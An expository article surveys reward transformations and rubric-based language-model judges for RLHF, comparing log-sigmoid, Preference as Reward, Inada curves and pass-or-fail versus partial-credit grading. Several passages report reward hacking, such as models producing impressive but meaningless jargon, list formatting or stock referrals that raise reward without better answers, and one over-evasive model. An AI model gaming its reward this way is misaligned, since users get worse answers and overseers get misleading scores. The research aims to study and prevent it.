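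For harmlessness, they use canned refusals such as "I can't answer that", which are safe replies to any request. Refusals are useless as a reference for helpfulness because almost any real attempt beats them. For helpfulness, they instead sample 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model, score them with the reward model, and use the 85th percentile of the rewards as the reference. They also train two more models to predict the mean and standard deviation of these rewards for any prompt. If the rewards are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1, an answer with the mean reward scores $\sigma(-1.04) \approx 0.26$. If all 64 answers are bad, the reference is bad too, as with a desirability curve set from poor trial products.

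Wang and colleagues also tested each half of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, since it only shifts each prompt's rewards by a constant. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference reward of 0 on every prompt did worse than raw reward, because raw reward has no zero point shared across prompts and the log-sigmoid therefore flattened at the wrong reward levels.

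When Wang and colleagues train on helpfulness and harmlessness together, they also use the reference to set priorities. They usually take the median answer as the reference for both. In one experiment, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because a weighted sum of raw rewards had worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness. If the helpfulness rewards have a standard deviation of 1, this lowers the median answer's helpfulness score from 0.50 to 0.34, although the answer is as helpful as before. Engineers make the same mistake when they raise a desirability exponent because a property is important.

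Another option is to score an output by the share of many references that it matches or beats. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on this share, which always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the order of the rewards, so the reward model's arbitrary zero and units don't affect it. However, the share is a noisy estimate. If an answer beats a share $q$ of all possible references, the standard error with $n$ references is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, or 0.09 for a middling answer and 30 references. The share also can't separate very good answers from even better ones. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates that an answer truly at the 99th percentile matches or beats all 30 references 74 per cent of the time ($0.99^{30}$), and so gets the highest possible score.

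### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper they have since revised, leave out the logarithm and use the probability itself as the reward. They call the method Preference as Reward. With $M$ reference responses, it averages the probability of beating each one:

$$u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

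Fu and colleagues use ten references by default, but one worked about as well in their tests. Their references are ordinary answers from the starting model, so a score of 0.5 means a response is about as good as the model's answers before training. In Wang and colleagues' helpfulness score, 0.5 means a response is as good as one of the starting model's better answers.

A more general formula shows how the methods are related. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), an unrelated paper with a similar name, describes training that maximises the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus the KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability of being preferred and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. According to *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), standard training corresponds to making $\Psi$ the inverse of the sigmoid. For a single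 reference response, this gives three rewards:

- $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the raw reward measured from the reference
- $\log p$, the log-sigmoid
- $p$, Preference as Reward

All three put every set of answers in the same order. They differ only in spacing, as the robot's score and its square did.

### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe how much a person gains from more of a good such as bread. Each extra loaf is worth less than the one before, its value shrinks towards nothing as the loaves pile up, and the first crumb is worth an enormous amount to someone who is starving. The transformation is

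$$u = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho} & r > \tau \\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

and the first line becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$ when $\rho = 1$. The threshold $\tau$ is the reward that counts as good enough. The penalty $\beta$ is the slope below the threshold, so $\beta = 2$ makes each missing unit of reward count double. The curvature $\rho$ sets how quickly the curve flattens above the threshold, and $\rho = 0$ leaves it straight.

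The formula captures only part of the economic idea. Its slope is constant below the threshold, so an answer far below the threshold gains no more from each extra unit than one just below it. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, like the fixed reference that did worse than raw reward in Wang and colleagues' test.

### Where the curves part

The table compares the three transformations with $\beta = 2$, $\rho = 1$ and the Inada threshold set at the reference. The slope is the gain from one more unit of raw reward at that point, so it shows how strongly training pushes for improvement.

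| Raw reward minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Slope | Plain sigmoid | Slope | Inada | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 | −8.00 | 2.00 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | −4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.00 | 2.00 below, 1.00 above |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The log-sigmoid and the plain sigmoid are equally flat four units above the reference. Four units below it, the log-sigmoid still has a slope of 0.98, but the plain sigmoid is as flat as it is above. A model trained on the plain sigmoid therefore gets almost no extra reward for improving a terrible answer to a merely bad one. Fu and colleagues argue that scores below the reference are fairly safe to optimise and that the reward should rise quickly there, but the plain sigmoid they use rises quickly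 only near the reference. It works in their experiments because the model's answers are already about as good as the reference when training starts.

Only the plain sigmoid is a satisfaction function as it stands, because it is the only one of the three with both a lower and an upper bound. The log-sigmoid and the Inada transformation have no lower bound. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound of 0, and the Inada transformation has an upper bound only if $\rho$ is greater than 1.

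The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which pushes training towards cautious policies. Suppose one policy always gives answers with a 0.5 chance of beating the reference, while another gives a 0.9 answer half the time and a 0.2 answer otherwise. The second policy has the higher average probability, 0.55, so Preference as Reward scores it higher. But its average logarithm equals that of a steady 0.42 ($\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2}$), so the log-sigmoid scores the steady policy higher. That caution is an advantage when bad answers do serious damage, as they might in medical advice, but it helps little when a user can discard a bad answer and ask again.

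### What happened in training

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models of 220 million parameters, on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They repeated the training with different KL penalties. At every distance from the starting model, the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than raw reward when judged by either a larger reward model or a language model. Models trained with the log-sigmoid also relied less on tricks that raise the reward without improving the answer, such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

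Fu and colleagues got a less favourable result for the log-sigmoid. They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the return and makes answers more likely if they do better than predicted. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate against the starting model, which they report adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench gives a grade from 0 to 10.

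| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |

Training on raw reward led to reward hacking, where the reward kept rising while the model's answers got worse. When asked for help with a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, one model trained this way produced a string of impressive technical words that made no sense.

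The table is clearer evidence for bounding the reward than for interpreting it as a probability. Min-max scaling maps the lowest and highest rewards seen so far to 0 and 1, so its scores don't measure people's choices, yet it came within four points of Preference as Reward. The difference became clearer during a second pass through the training data, when the min-max model deteriorated but the Preference as Reward model didn't.

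When Fu and colleagues compared their method with the log-sigmoid, they gave the log-sigmoid an 85th-percentile reference and their own method ordinary answers as references. Either the curve or the reference could therefore explain the 23-point gap.

Raw reward might also have done better under different settings. The KL penalty in this experiment had a weight of only 0.005. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of a model trained on raw reward. The figures also describe each model after one full pass through the data. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Preference as Reward does little to raise the best win rate reached at any point in training. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right time.

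Results on other models were mixed. In PPO training on a different dataset, raw reward drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, but both stayed stable with Preference as Reward. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward.

The effect was weaker under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Preference as Reward raised Llama3.1-8B's final win rate from about 0.52 to 0.62 but made little difference for Gemma2-2B. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better when trained on the raw reward (0.84 against 0.81).

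Fu and colleagues think their method helps mainly by stabilising the critic, which GRPO lacks. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably matters as well, because it largely undoes the flattening. For three answers that are 3, 4 and 5 units above the reference, Preference as Reward gives scores between 0.953 and 0.993, a range of only 0.04. GRPO stretches these scores to −1.36, 0.35 and 1.01, close to the −1.22, 0 and 1.22 it would have computed from raw reward.

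Direct Preference Optimization trains the language model on the comparisons themselves and never computes a score. It reached a win rate of about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, higher than either GRPO run.

### The Inada results

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, with $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\rho = 1$. They then compared this model with one trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards, using a larger Gemma model as the judge.

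| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Ties | Helpfulness win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| No extra penalty ($\beta = 1$) | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |
| No flattening ($\rho = 0$) | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |

These win rates leave out ties, so the 0.75 overstates how often the transformed model won. The judge preferred the transformed model's answer on harmlessness in about 34 per cent of all comparisons, preferred the other model's in about 11 per cent, and called the rest ties.

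The results offer little support for the flattening. In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that the full transformation scores 0.61 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness, if each tie counts as half a win. Without the flattening it scores 0.57 and 0.59, a slightly higher average. Removing the penalty had a much larger effect, making the model so evasive that it lost almost every decided comparison on helpfulness. This is puzzling, because one would expect a lighter penalty for harm to make a model less evasive. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is somewhat sensitive to its settings.

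### Small models and model judges

All of these experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters, and almost all the judges were language models or reward models. Such a judge may share a reward model's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers, and so miss the faults that training has exploited.

In a small human check by Fu and colleagues, two of the authors judged 200 pairs of answers from one of the Preference as Reward runs. They preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure from GPT-5-nano, the model judge for that run, was 68.5 per cent. On individual pairs, each author agreed with the judge about 75 per cent of the time and with the other author 78 per cent. This is decent evidence that the judge's average was about right for that run, but it doesn't cover the comparison between methods on Gemma2-2B, which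 used a different judge and different data.

The paper also tests whether the score is accurate as a probability. The reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference matched the actual win rate according to the judge fairly well up to about 0.8, but less well above that. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 therefore lies in a range where the predictions were unreliable.

### Winning often and winning by a lot

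The main objection to this kind of score is that it measures how often people prefer an output, not how much better the output is. Whitfill and Slocum give two examples. In the first, two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same size.

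Comparisons distort a satisfaction score most for responses worse than the reference. If the reference is a good answer, a copy of it with one spelling mistake loses almost every comparison, and so does an answer that could poison someone, so both score close to 0.

The stopping robot example shows the same problem. Suppose the reference is the half-metre stop and viewers judge distances with a small random error, so that a stop at distance $e$ beats the reference with probability $\sigma((0.5-e)/0.05)$. A 0.6 m stop then scores 0.12, although people who call 0.5 m half satisfactory would hardly call 0.6 m a near failure. If the camera is farther away and the viewers' errors are ten times as large, the same stop scores 0.45 because the difference is harder to see, even though the robot's performance hasn't changed.

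Defenders of comparisons can reply that how much raters disagree indicates how large an improvement is. Some raters overlook a slight improvement or care more about something else, while nearly all prefer a response that is much better. The Bradley–Terry model formalizes this by making the probability that a response wins rise with its advantage in hidden reward.

The reply works only if the noise is about the same for every pair. Shah and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry model with an explicit noise level $s$, so that the probability of winning is $\sigma(\text{difference}/s)$. A difference of 1 with a noise level of 0.2 and a difference of 10 with a noise level of 2 both give a probability of 0.993. Spelling mistakes have low noise because everyone agrees that they are mistakes, so people's choices make them look more important than they are.

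Real data make it even harder to recover the size of a difference. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how often people would choose each answer. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. But when Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for each improvement, the amounts didn't follow the distribution that the Bradley–Terry model implies.

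Using several references of different quality would help distinguish the misspelled copy from the dangerous answer. The misspelled copy would lose to the good reference but beat all the mediocre ones, while the dangerous answer would lose to nearly all the references. If people rated ten references 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and always recognised the better of two answers, the share of references that an answer beats would be within 0.05 of its own rating. People would still have to rate the ten references first, but could then score each new answer using only comparisons.

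## Written criteria scored by a language-model judge, and the dispute over partial credit

A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not what they wanted from it. The designer can also define a satisfaction score by stating what people want in a written criterion, such as "tells the patient when to seek urgent care". A language-model judge then scores how far each answer meets the criterion.

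Written criteria suit objectives that have no natural measurement, such as "answer helpfully". A doctor, for example, can list what a helpful answer to a particular patient would contain. People can inspect this list before training starts, as they can with a designer's curve. The language-model judge then scores every new answer against the list, so no person has to rate it.

But a written criterion usually defines only what scores 0 and what scores 1. "Stops close to the mark" doesn't specify the score for stopping half a metre away, and adding "half a metre off counts as half met" would turn the criterion back into a designer's anchor. The judge therefore has to choose the scores in between, and researchers disagree about whether it can do this well.

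### Four ways to score one criterion

- The judge answers pass or fail, which counts as 1 or 0.
- The judge chooses between "fully met", "partly met" and "not met", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
- The judge gives a rating from 1 to 10, which the designer converts to a score by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9.
- The designer reads the probability that the judge assigned to each possible grade and averages the grades with those probabilities as weights.

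Suppose a judge scores the stopping robot on the criterion "stops close to the mark". People call the half-metre stop half satisfactory, but a pass-or-fail judge must score it 0 or 1. If it scores 0, training favours the bold policy, however small its chance of a perfect stop. If it scores 1, training favours the cautious policy unless the bold one never fails. With three grades, the judge can give the half-metre stop 0.5, but must then give a one-metre stop, which people rated 0.2, the same score as either the half-metre stop or the two-metre skid.

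A 1-to-10 rating can represent all these levels if the judge uses the whole range. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn that language models often give most outputs the same rating, such as 3 out of 5. Their software therefore favours a few levels, each with a clear description. It also scores each criterion in a separate call, so that a fluent style is less likely to raise the mark for accuracy. The judge can also reply that it can't assess a criterion.

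### Weighting the grades by the judge's probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it might print next. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, read these probabilities at the point where the judge prints a rating from 1 to 5. They rescale the probabilities of the five digits to add up to 1, then compute the expected rating and its variance:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k), \qquad V = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (k-E)^2\,p(k)$$

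Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.05 to a rating of 2, 0.25 to 3, 0.60 to 4 and 0.10 to 5. The expected rating is

$$2(0.05) + 3(0.25) + 4(0.60) + 5(0.10) = 3.75,$$

or $(3.75-1)/4 \approx 0.69$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The single most likely rating is 4, which would score 0.75. Liu and colleagues divide the expected rating by 5 instead, so the worst possible answer gets 0.2. This makes no difference to training with GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of answers, but 0.2 is the wrong satisfaction score for a complete failure.

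To combine several judges, the method weights each one by its confidence, $1/(1+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of its rating. The judge above has a variance of 0.49 and a weight of 0.67. If a second judge gives a probability of 0.90 to a rating of 3 and 0.10 to a rating of 4, its expected rating is 3.1, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. The weighted average is 3.37, slightly closer to the second judge's rating than the plain average of 3.43.

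The variance matters because very different distributions of ratings can have the same average. A judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has an expected rating of 3, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 3, but the first judge's weight is only 0.2.

These probabilities describe how likely the judge is to print each grade. They may not match the share of people who would choose that grade, so the average still needs checking against human ratings. Averaging also treats the grades as evenly spaced, whether they come from the judge or from people.

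### Desired and undesired content on one scale

Many rubrics list both things an answer should contain and things it should avoid. A high mark is good news for "states how often to attend check-ups" and bad news for "makes unsupported claims". Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, convert both kinds of mark to a fulfilment score:

$$u = b + (1-2b)\,a$$

Here $a$ is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how fully the described content is present. The reference value $b$ is 0 for desired content and 1 for undesired content, so $u$ equals $a$ for desired content and $1-a$ for undesired content.

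To score a whole answer, the method weights the fulfilment scores and subtracts the credit that an answer would get just for avoiding mistakes:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k u_k - B}{P}, \qquad B = \sum_k w_k b_k, \qquad P = \sum_k w_k(1-b_k)$$

An invented example shows how this works for a patient who asks about check-ups after a heart operation.

| Criterion | Weight | $b$ | Judge's mark | Fulfilment | Weighted |
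|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States how often to attend | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Asks where the patient lives | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Makes unsupported claims | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The weighted scores add up to 12, $B$ is 5 and $P$ is 10, so the answer scores 0.7. A blank answer scores $(5-5)/10 = 0$, whereas a plain weighted average of the fulfilment scores would give it $5/15 \approx 0.33$ for making no false claims. However, most people would prefer a blank answer to one containing only false claims, and the method scores both 0 because it raises negative totals to 0.

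Fan and Yoon's judge scores each criterion on whether the answer meets the requirement correctly, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of these scores becomes the criterion's score. Taking the minimum also depends on the common direction, because a higher score must always mean a better answer.

The researchers added the extra checks after testing ordinary pass-or-fail judging. They took 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to pass it. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8 per cent. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but rates this high suggest many passes didn't depend on the required content. Adding a middle grade wouldn't fix this, because a judge that misses an omission can award full marks on any scale.

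The evidence that the checks improve training is weaker. Removing them lowered the score by 1.22 points on the hard subset of HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### Training on rubric-guided ratings

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether written criteria improve training. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward as a rating from 1 to 10. The table gives the trained models' HealthBench scores under four versions of this reward.

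| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the plain version, the judge compared each answer directly with the reference answer. In the rubric version, a language model used the reference answer as a guide when writing the rubric. Giving the judge either the reference answer or the rubric added about 8 points, and giving it both added 12. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through an example or a list. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8 per cent.

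HealthBench grades answers against written criteria, which may favour models trained on rubrics. Rubric-guided training beat plain ratings by up to 7 per cent in relative terms on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't have this problem.

The judge used for the 35.9 per cent figure read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the figure isn't evidence for pass-or-fail checklists. Gunjal and colleagues also tried checking each criterion separately and adding up the weighted passes. This gave designers more control, but the overall rating did best in their main experiments.

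The sum is also poorly scaled because it counts avoiding a mistake as a pass, which gives credit even to a blank answer. With one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important criterion (0.7) and one mistake to avoid (0.9), a blank answer scores $0.9/2.6 \approx 0.35$. Fan and Yoon's subtraction would give it 0.

To study agreement with human preferences, Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that health practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions, on roughly 3,000 prompts. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher rating more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. This is good evidence that a rubric helps a judge rank answers, but it doesn't show whether the gaps between the judge's scores match the gaps between human ratings. Answers from a model in training may also differ in ways that the alterations didn't cover.

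### The case against partial credit

The best-known numerical evidence against a middle grade comes from *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 101 research questions and 2,593 human-written criteria. Nine experts graded 303 reports from three commercial research systems, and three language models graded the same reports.

Sharma and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with experts by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each grade. For a given grade, precision is how often the experts gave it when the judge did, and recall is how often the judge gave it when the experts did. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

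They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell systems apart. Both scales did rank the three systems identically:

| System | Score with three grades | Score with two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 |

That is a weak test, because each system's score averages thousands of verdicts. In training, the reward has to distinguish between individual answers to the same prompt.

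StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) says the company began training its research model with three grades, but found that judges agreed less with each other and with experts on the middle one, "partially satisfied". The report gives no figures for the difference. StepFun then dropped that grade, so a partly met requirement earns nothing and a partly committed mistake incurs the full penalty.

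Removing the middle grade still requires deciding what a partial result is worth. StepFun's rule always moves that grade down to 0 on the fulfilment scale. Sharma and colleagues instead relabel every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", so an answer that partly makes a mistake is treated as not having made it. A report that is partly off topic would therefore lose all the points at stake under StepFun's rule and none under theirs.

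StepFun also wants to stop a model from earning reward for low-quality work. Suppose one answer half meets each of ten equally weighted criteria, and another fully meets five and misses the rest. With partial credit, both score 0.5. With pass-or-fail scoring, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 0.5. Pass-or-fail scoring is better if half-met criteria are useless, as half a dosage instruction would be, but worse if they are still helpful, as a slightly vague explanation might be.

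Strictness can also slow learning. If all the answers that GRPO samples for a prompt fail a criterion, they all get the same reward for that criterion, even if some came close. The model then gets no credit for improving from a useless attempt to a partial one.

Splitting a criterion into separate pass-or-fail checks can avoid some of these problems. An answer that explains a drug's benefits but omits its side effects partly meets the criterion "explains the benefits and side effects". If the designer writes two criteria instead, the answer passes one and fails the other. A long rubric of such checks can still produce a finely graded total. Splitting doesn't work for "explains the risks clearly", because clarity comes in degrees.

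### What a single cutoff hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues mathematically for keeping a middle grade. Cole assumes, as in ordinal regression, that each answer has a hidden score and that the judge passes the answer if its score is above a fixed cutoff $\tau$. Stretching the scores multiplies every answer's distance from the cutoff by the same factor, so no answer crosses the cutoff and no verdict changes.

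Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 and three answers have hidden scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Stretching by a factor of 1.5 moves them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.85. The first two still fail and the third still passes. If the judge also has a cutoff of 0.45 between "not met" and "partly met", the middle answer drops from "partly met" to "not met", which reveals the stretch.

Cole proves that three grades always reveal such a stretch if the hidden scores follow a normal distribution before and after it, and the cutoffs stay put. The argument for one criterion is short. Let the hidden scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of answers below the cutoff determines

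$$\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A stretch multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the share stays the same. With two cutoffs, the shares determine both $(\tau_1-\mu)/\sigma$ and $(\tau_2-\mu)/\sigma$, and subtracting the first from the second gives $(\tau_2-\tau_1)/\sigma$. Since the distance between the cutoffs is fixed, this determines $\sigma$, and either share then determines $\mu$. Cole extends the result to several criteria and shows that a stretch can't be detected even from the full pattern of passes and failures across them.

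Cole measured how visible a stretch would be by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems (MATH-500), university science problems (SciBench) and HealthBench. Another language model graded the mathematics and science answers on seven criteria per subject, scoring each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Cole fitted the hidden-score model to 8,192 early answers per subject, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 test cases.

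With pass-or-fail grading, the predicted verdicts were identical before and after the stretch in all 14 cases, as the theorem requires. With three grades, a test on 1,024 answers would detect the stretch at least 96.5 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. This detection rate is an upper limit because the test is given the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which someone monitoring a real training run would have to estimate.

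The model's assumptions held only partly. On HealthBench, its predictions of how the share of each grade would change during training had an error of 0.142, compared with 0.106 for assuming no change. Cole suggests that a varied set of medical tasks may improve on different criteria at different rates, whereas the model assumes they move together. On mathematics and science, the cutoffs drifted by more than sampling noise could explain, which is a serious problem for the argument because a drifting cutoff can look like a change in the answers.

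If a model learns a style that raises the judge's hidden scores on every criterion in the way that real improvement would, the style and the improvement can't be told apart on any scale. Cole constructed such a case, but four searches through real training data found none. Detecting one would take outside evidence, such as known correct answers.

Cole reports no human validation, so a score of 0.5 in these experiments might not match what people consider "half met". The theorem shows that pass-or-fail grading discards information about how far answers fall short of or exceed the requirement. It doesn't show that training on three grades produces better answers, and the training runs didn't test this because they varied the weights on the criteria, not the number of grades. The theorem also covers only the verdicts a judge prints. Even with just two grades, the probability a judge assigns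 to a pass can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

### Why merging grades raises agreement

The agreement figures against partial credit have a flaw. Sharma and colleagues merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" and measured agreement again, instead of asking the judges separately for pass-or-fail verdicts. If an expert had chosen one of these two grades and the judge the other, their disagreement was now counted as agreement.

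An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how large this effect can be. The last column gives the average human score for the answers in each row, counting "partly" as 0.5.

| Judge's verdict | People: fully met | People: partly met | People: not met | People's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 38 | 10 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Partly met | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Not met | 4 | 5 | 18 | 0.24 |

The judge gave 21 answers its middle grade, which is supposed to mean a score of 0.50. People scored those answers 0.50 on average, although they chose the middle grade for only 5 of them. Merging the middle grade with "not met" gives all 48 answers in the two grades a score of 0, although people scored them 0.35 on average.

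| Measure | Three grades | Merged into two |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Macro F1 expected by chance | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared error against people's scores | 0.158 | 0.210 |
| The same, after replacing each verdict with people's average | 0.126 | 0.134 |

These F1 values fall within the ranges that Sharma and colleagues report, but here they come from the same verdicts on the same answers. Agreement rises by 0.20 while the score gets less accurate. Chance accounts for part of the rise, because a guess is more likely to match when there are fewer grades.

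The last row compares the two scales more fairly by replacing each verdict with the average human score it predicts. Three grades are then only slightly more accurate than pass or fail. Most of the extra error from pass or fail in this example comes from setting every failure to 0, which a designer could correct without adding a middle grade.

A fair comparison of pass-or-fail and three-grade scoring should use the same answers and criteria for both, and the judge should be asked a pass-or-fail question to get its pass-or-fail verdicts. Both scales should be compared with the same human ratings. Those ratings should be finer than three grades, such as the average of many people's ratings from 0 to 10, because otherwise they favour the three-grade judge. Researchers should then measure the error in the score as well as how often the labels match.

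Rao and Callison-Burch tested a language-model judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and its agreement with the reference labels depended heavily on whether near misses counted. For four criteria with ordered levels, the judge matched the label exactly only 38 to 58 per cent of the time but came within one level 85 to 93 per cent of the time. For factual accuracy, a pass-or-fail criterion, it matched 87 per cent of the time. The criteria differ in content as well as scale, so these results don't show which scale is better.

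Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't guarantee agreement either. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, two judges applied 931 pass-or-fail criteria to research reports and agreed on 78.5 per cent of verdicts. They disagreed on about 28 per cent of criteria involving critical analysis, but only about 15 per cent of those involving lists or depth of detail. When a language model rewrote the criteria in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark at greater length, macro F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.22, about the same as the difference between two-grade and three-grade scoring.

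### Filtering out disputed answers

StepFun removed the middle grade for every answer because judges often disagreed about it. Liu and colleagues keep five grades and exclude only the answers whose ratings the judges disagree on. If two judges' ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, such as 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, so that the answer has no effect on training.

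They trained a four-billion-parameter model with rubric-guided ratings and tested it on the English part of HealthBench.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| Worst of five single judges | 0.296 |
| Best of five single judges | 0.339 |
| Two judges, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| Two judges, confidence-weighted, disputed answers removed | 0.364 |

Confidence weighting alone did slightly worse than the best single judge, and it needed the filter to do better. GPT-4o-mini both supplied rewards and graded the results, but the filtered pair still came first when a model from another developer regraded the answers.

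The size of the gain is less certain. With a different pair of judges, the score on a sample of 1,000 conversations was 0.314 without filtering, 0.273 after removing 2 per cent of answers, 0.330 after removing 5 per cent and 0.301 after removing 9 per cent. It is hard to see why removing 2 per cent should hurt and 5 per cent should help, so chance variation between training runs probably explains some of these differences. The reported margins of error for HealthBench don't include that variation. On GPQA Diamond, where Liu and colleagues did repeat the training five times, the method scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, not a significant difference.

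The study also offers little guidance on how many grades to use. In a small test without filtering, a scale with five grades scored 0.263 and one with seven scored 0.254, a difference well within the margin of error.

In follow-up runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as judges, the filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 answers over disagreements between the two, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6 per cent of those. Two judges can therefore disagree often because one is more lenient, even if both rank the answers well. Correcting each judge's scores against human ratings might recover many of the answers that the filter removes.

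### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could begin with a few hundred answers and two sets of criteria, one of facts that an answer either states or omits and one of qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. About 20 people would rate each answer on each criterion from 0 to 10, using shared anchors, and the average of their ratings would be the target.

The researchers would then have one language model score the same answers in separate calls, using pass or fail, three grades, and a rating from 1 to 5, and record its probabilities. They would fit an increasing curve from each kind of score to the average human rating on half of the answers, then compare the errors on the other half. This would show whether the middle grade adds information beyond a pass-or-fail verdict or the probability of a pass.

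An accurate score can still be a poor reward, so the researchers would also need to train models with each version. Each version should use the same starting model, prompts, criteria and weights, and at least five runs to measure chance variation. People would then rate the answers without knowing which reward produced them. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 565 independent answers per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the average rating, before allowing for variation between runs.

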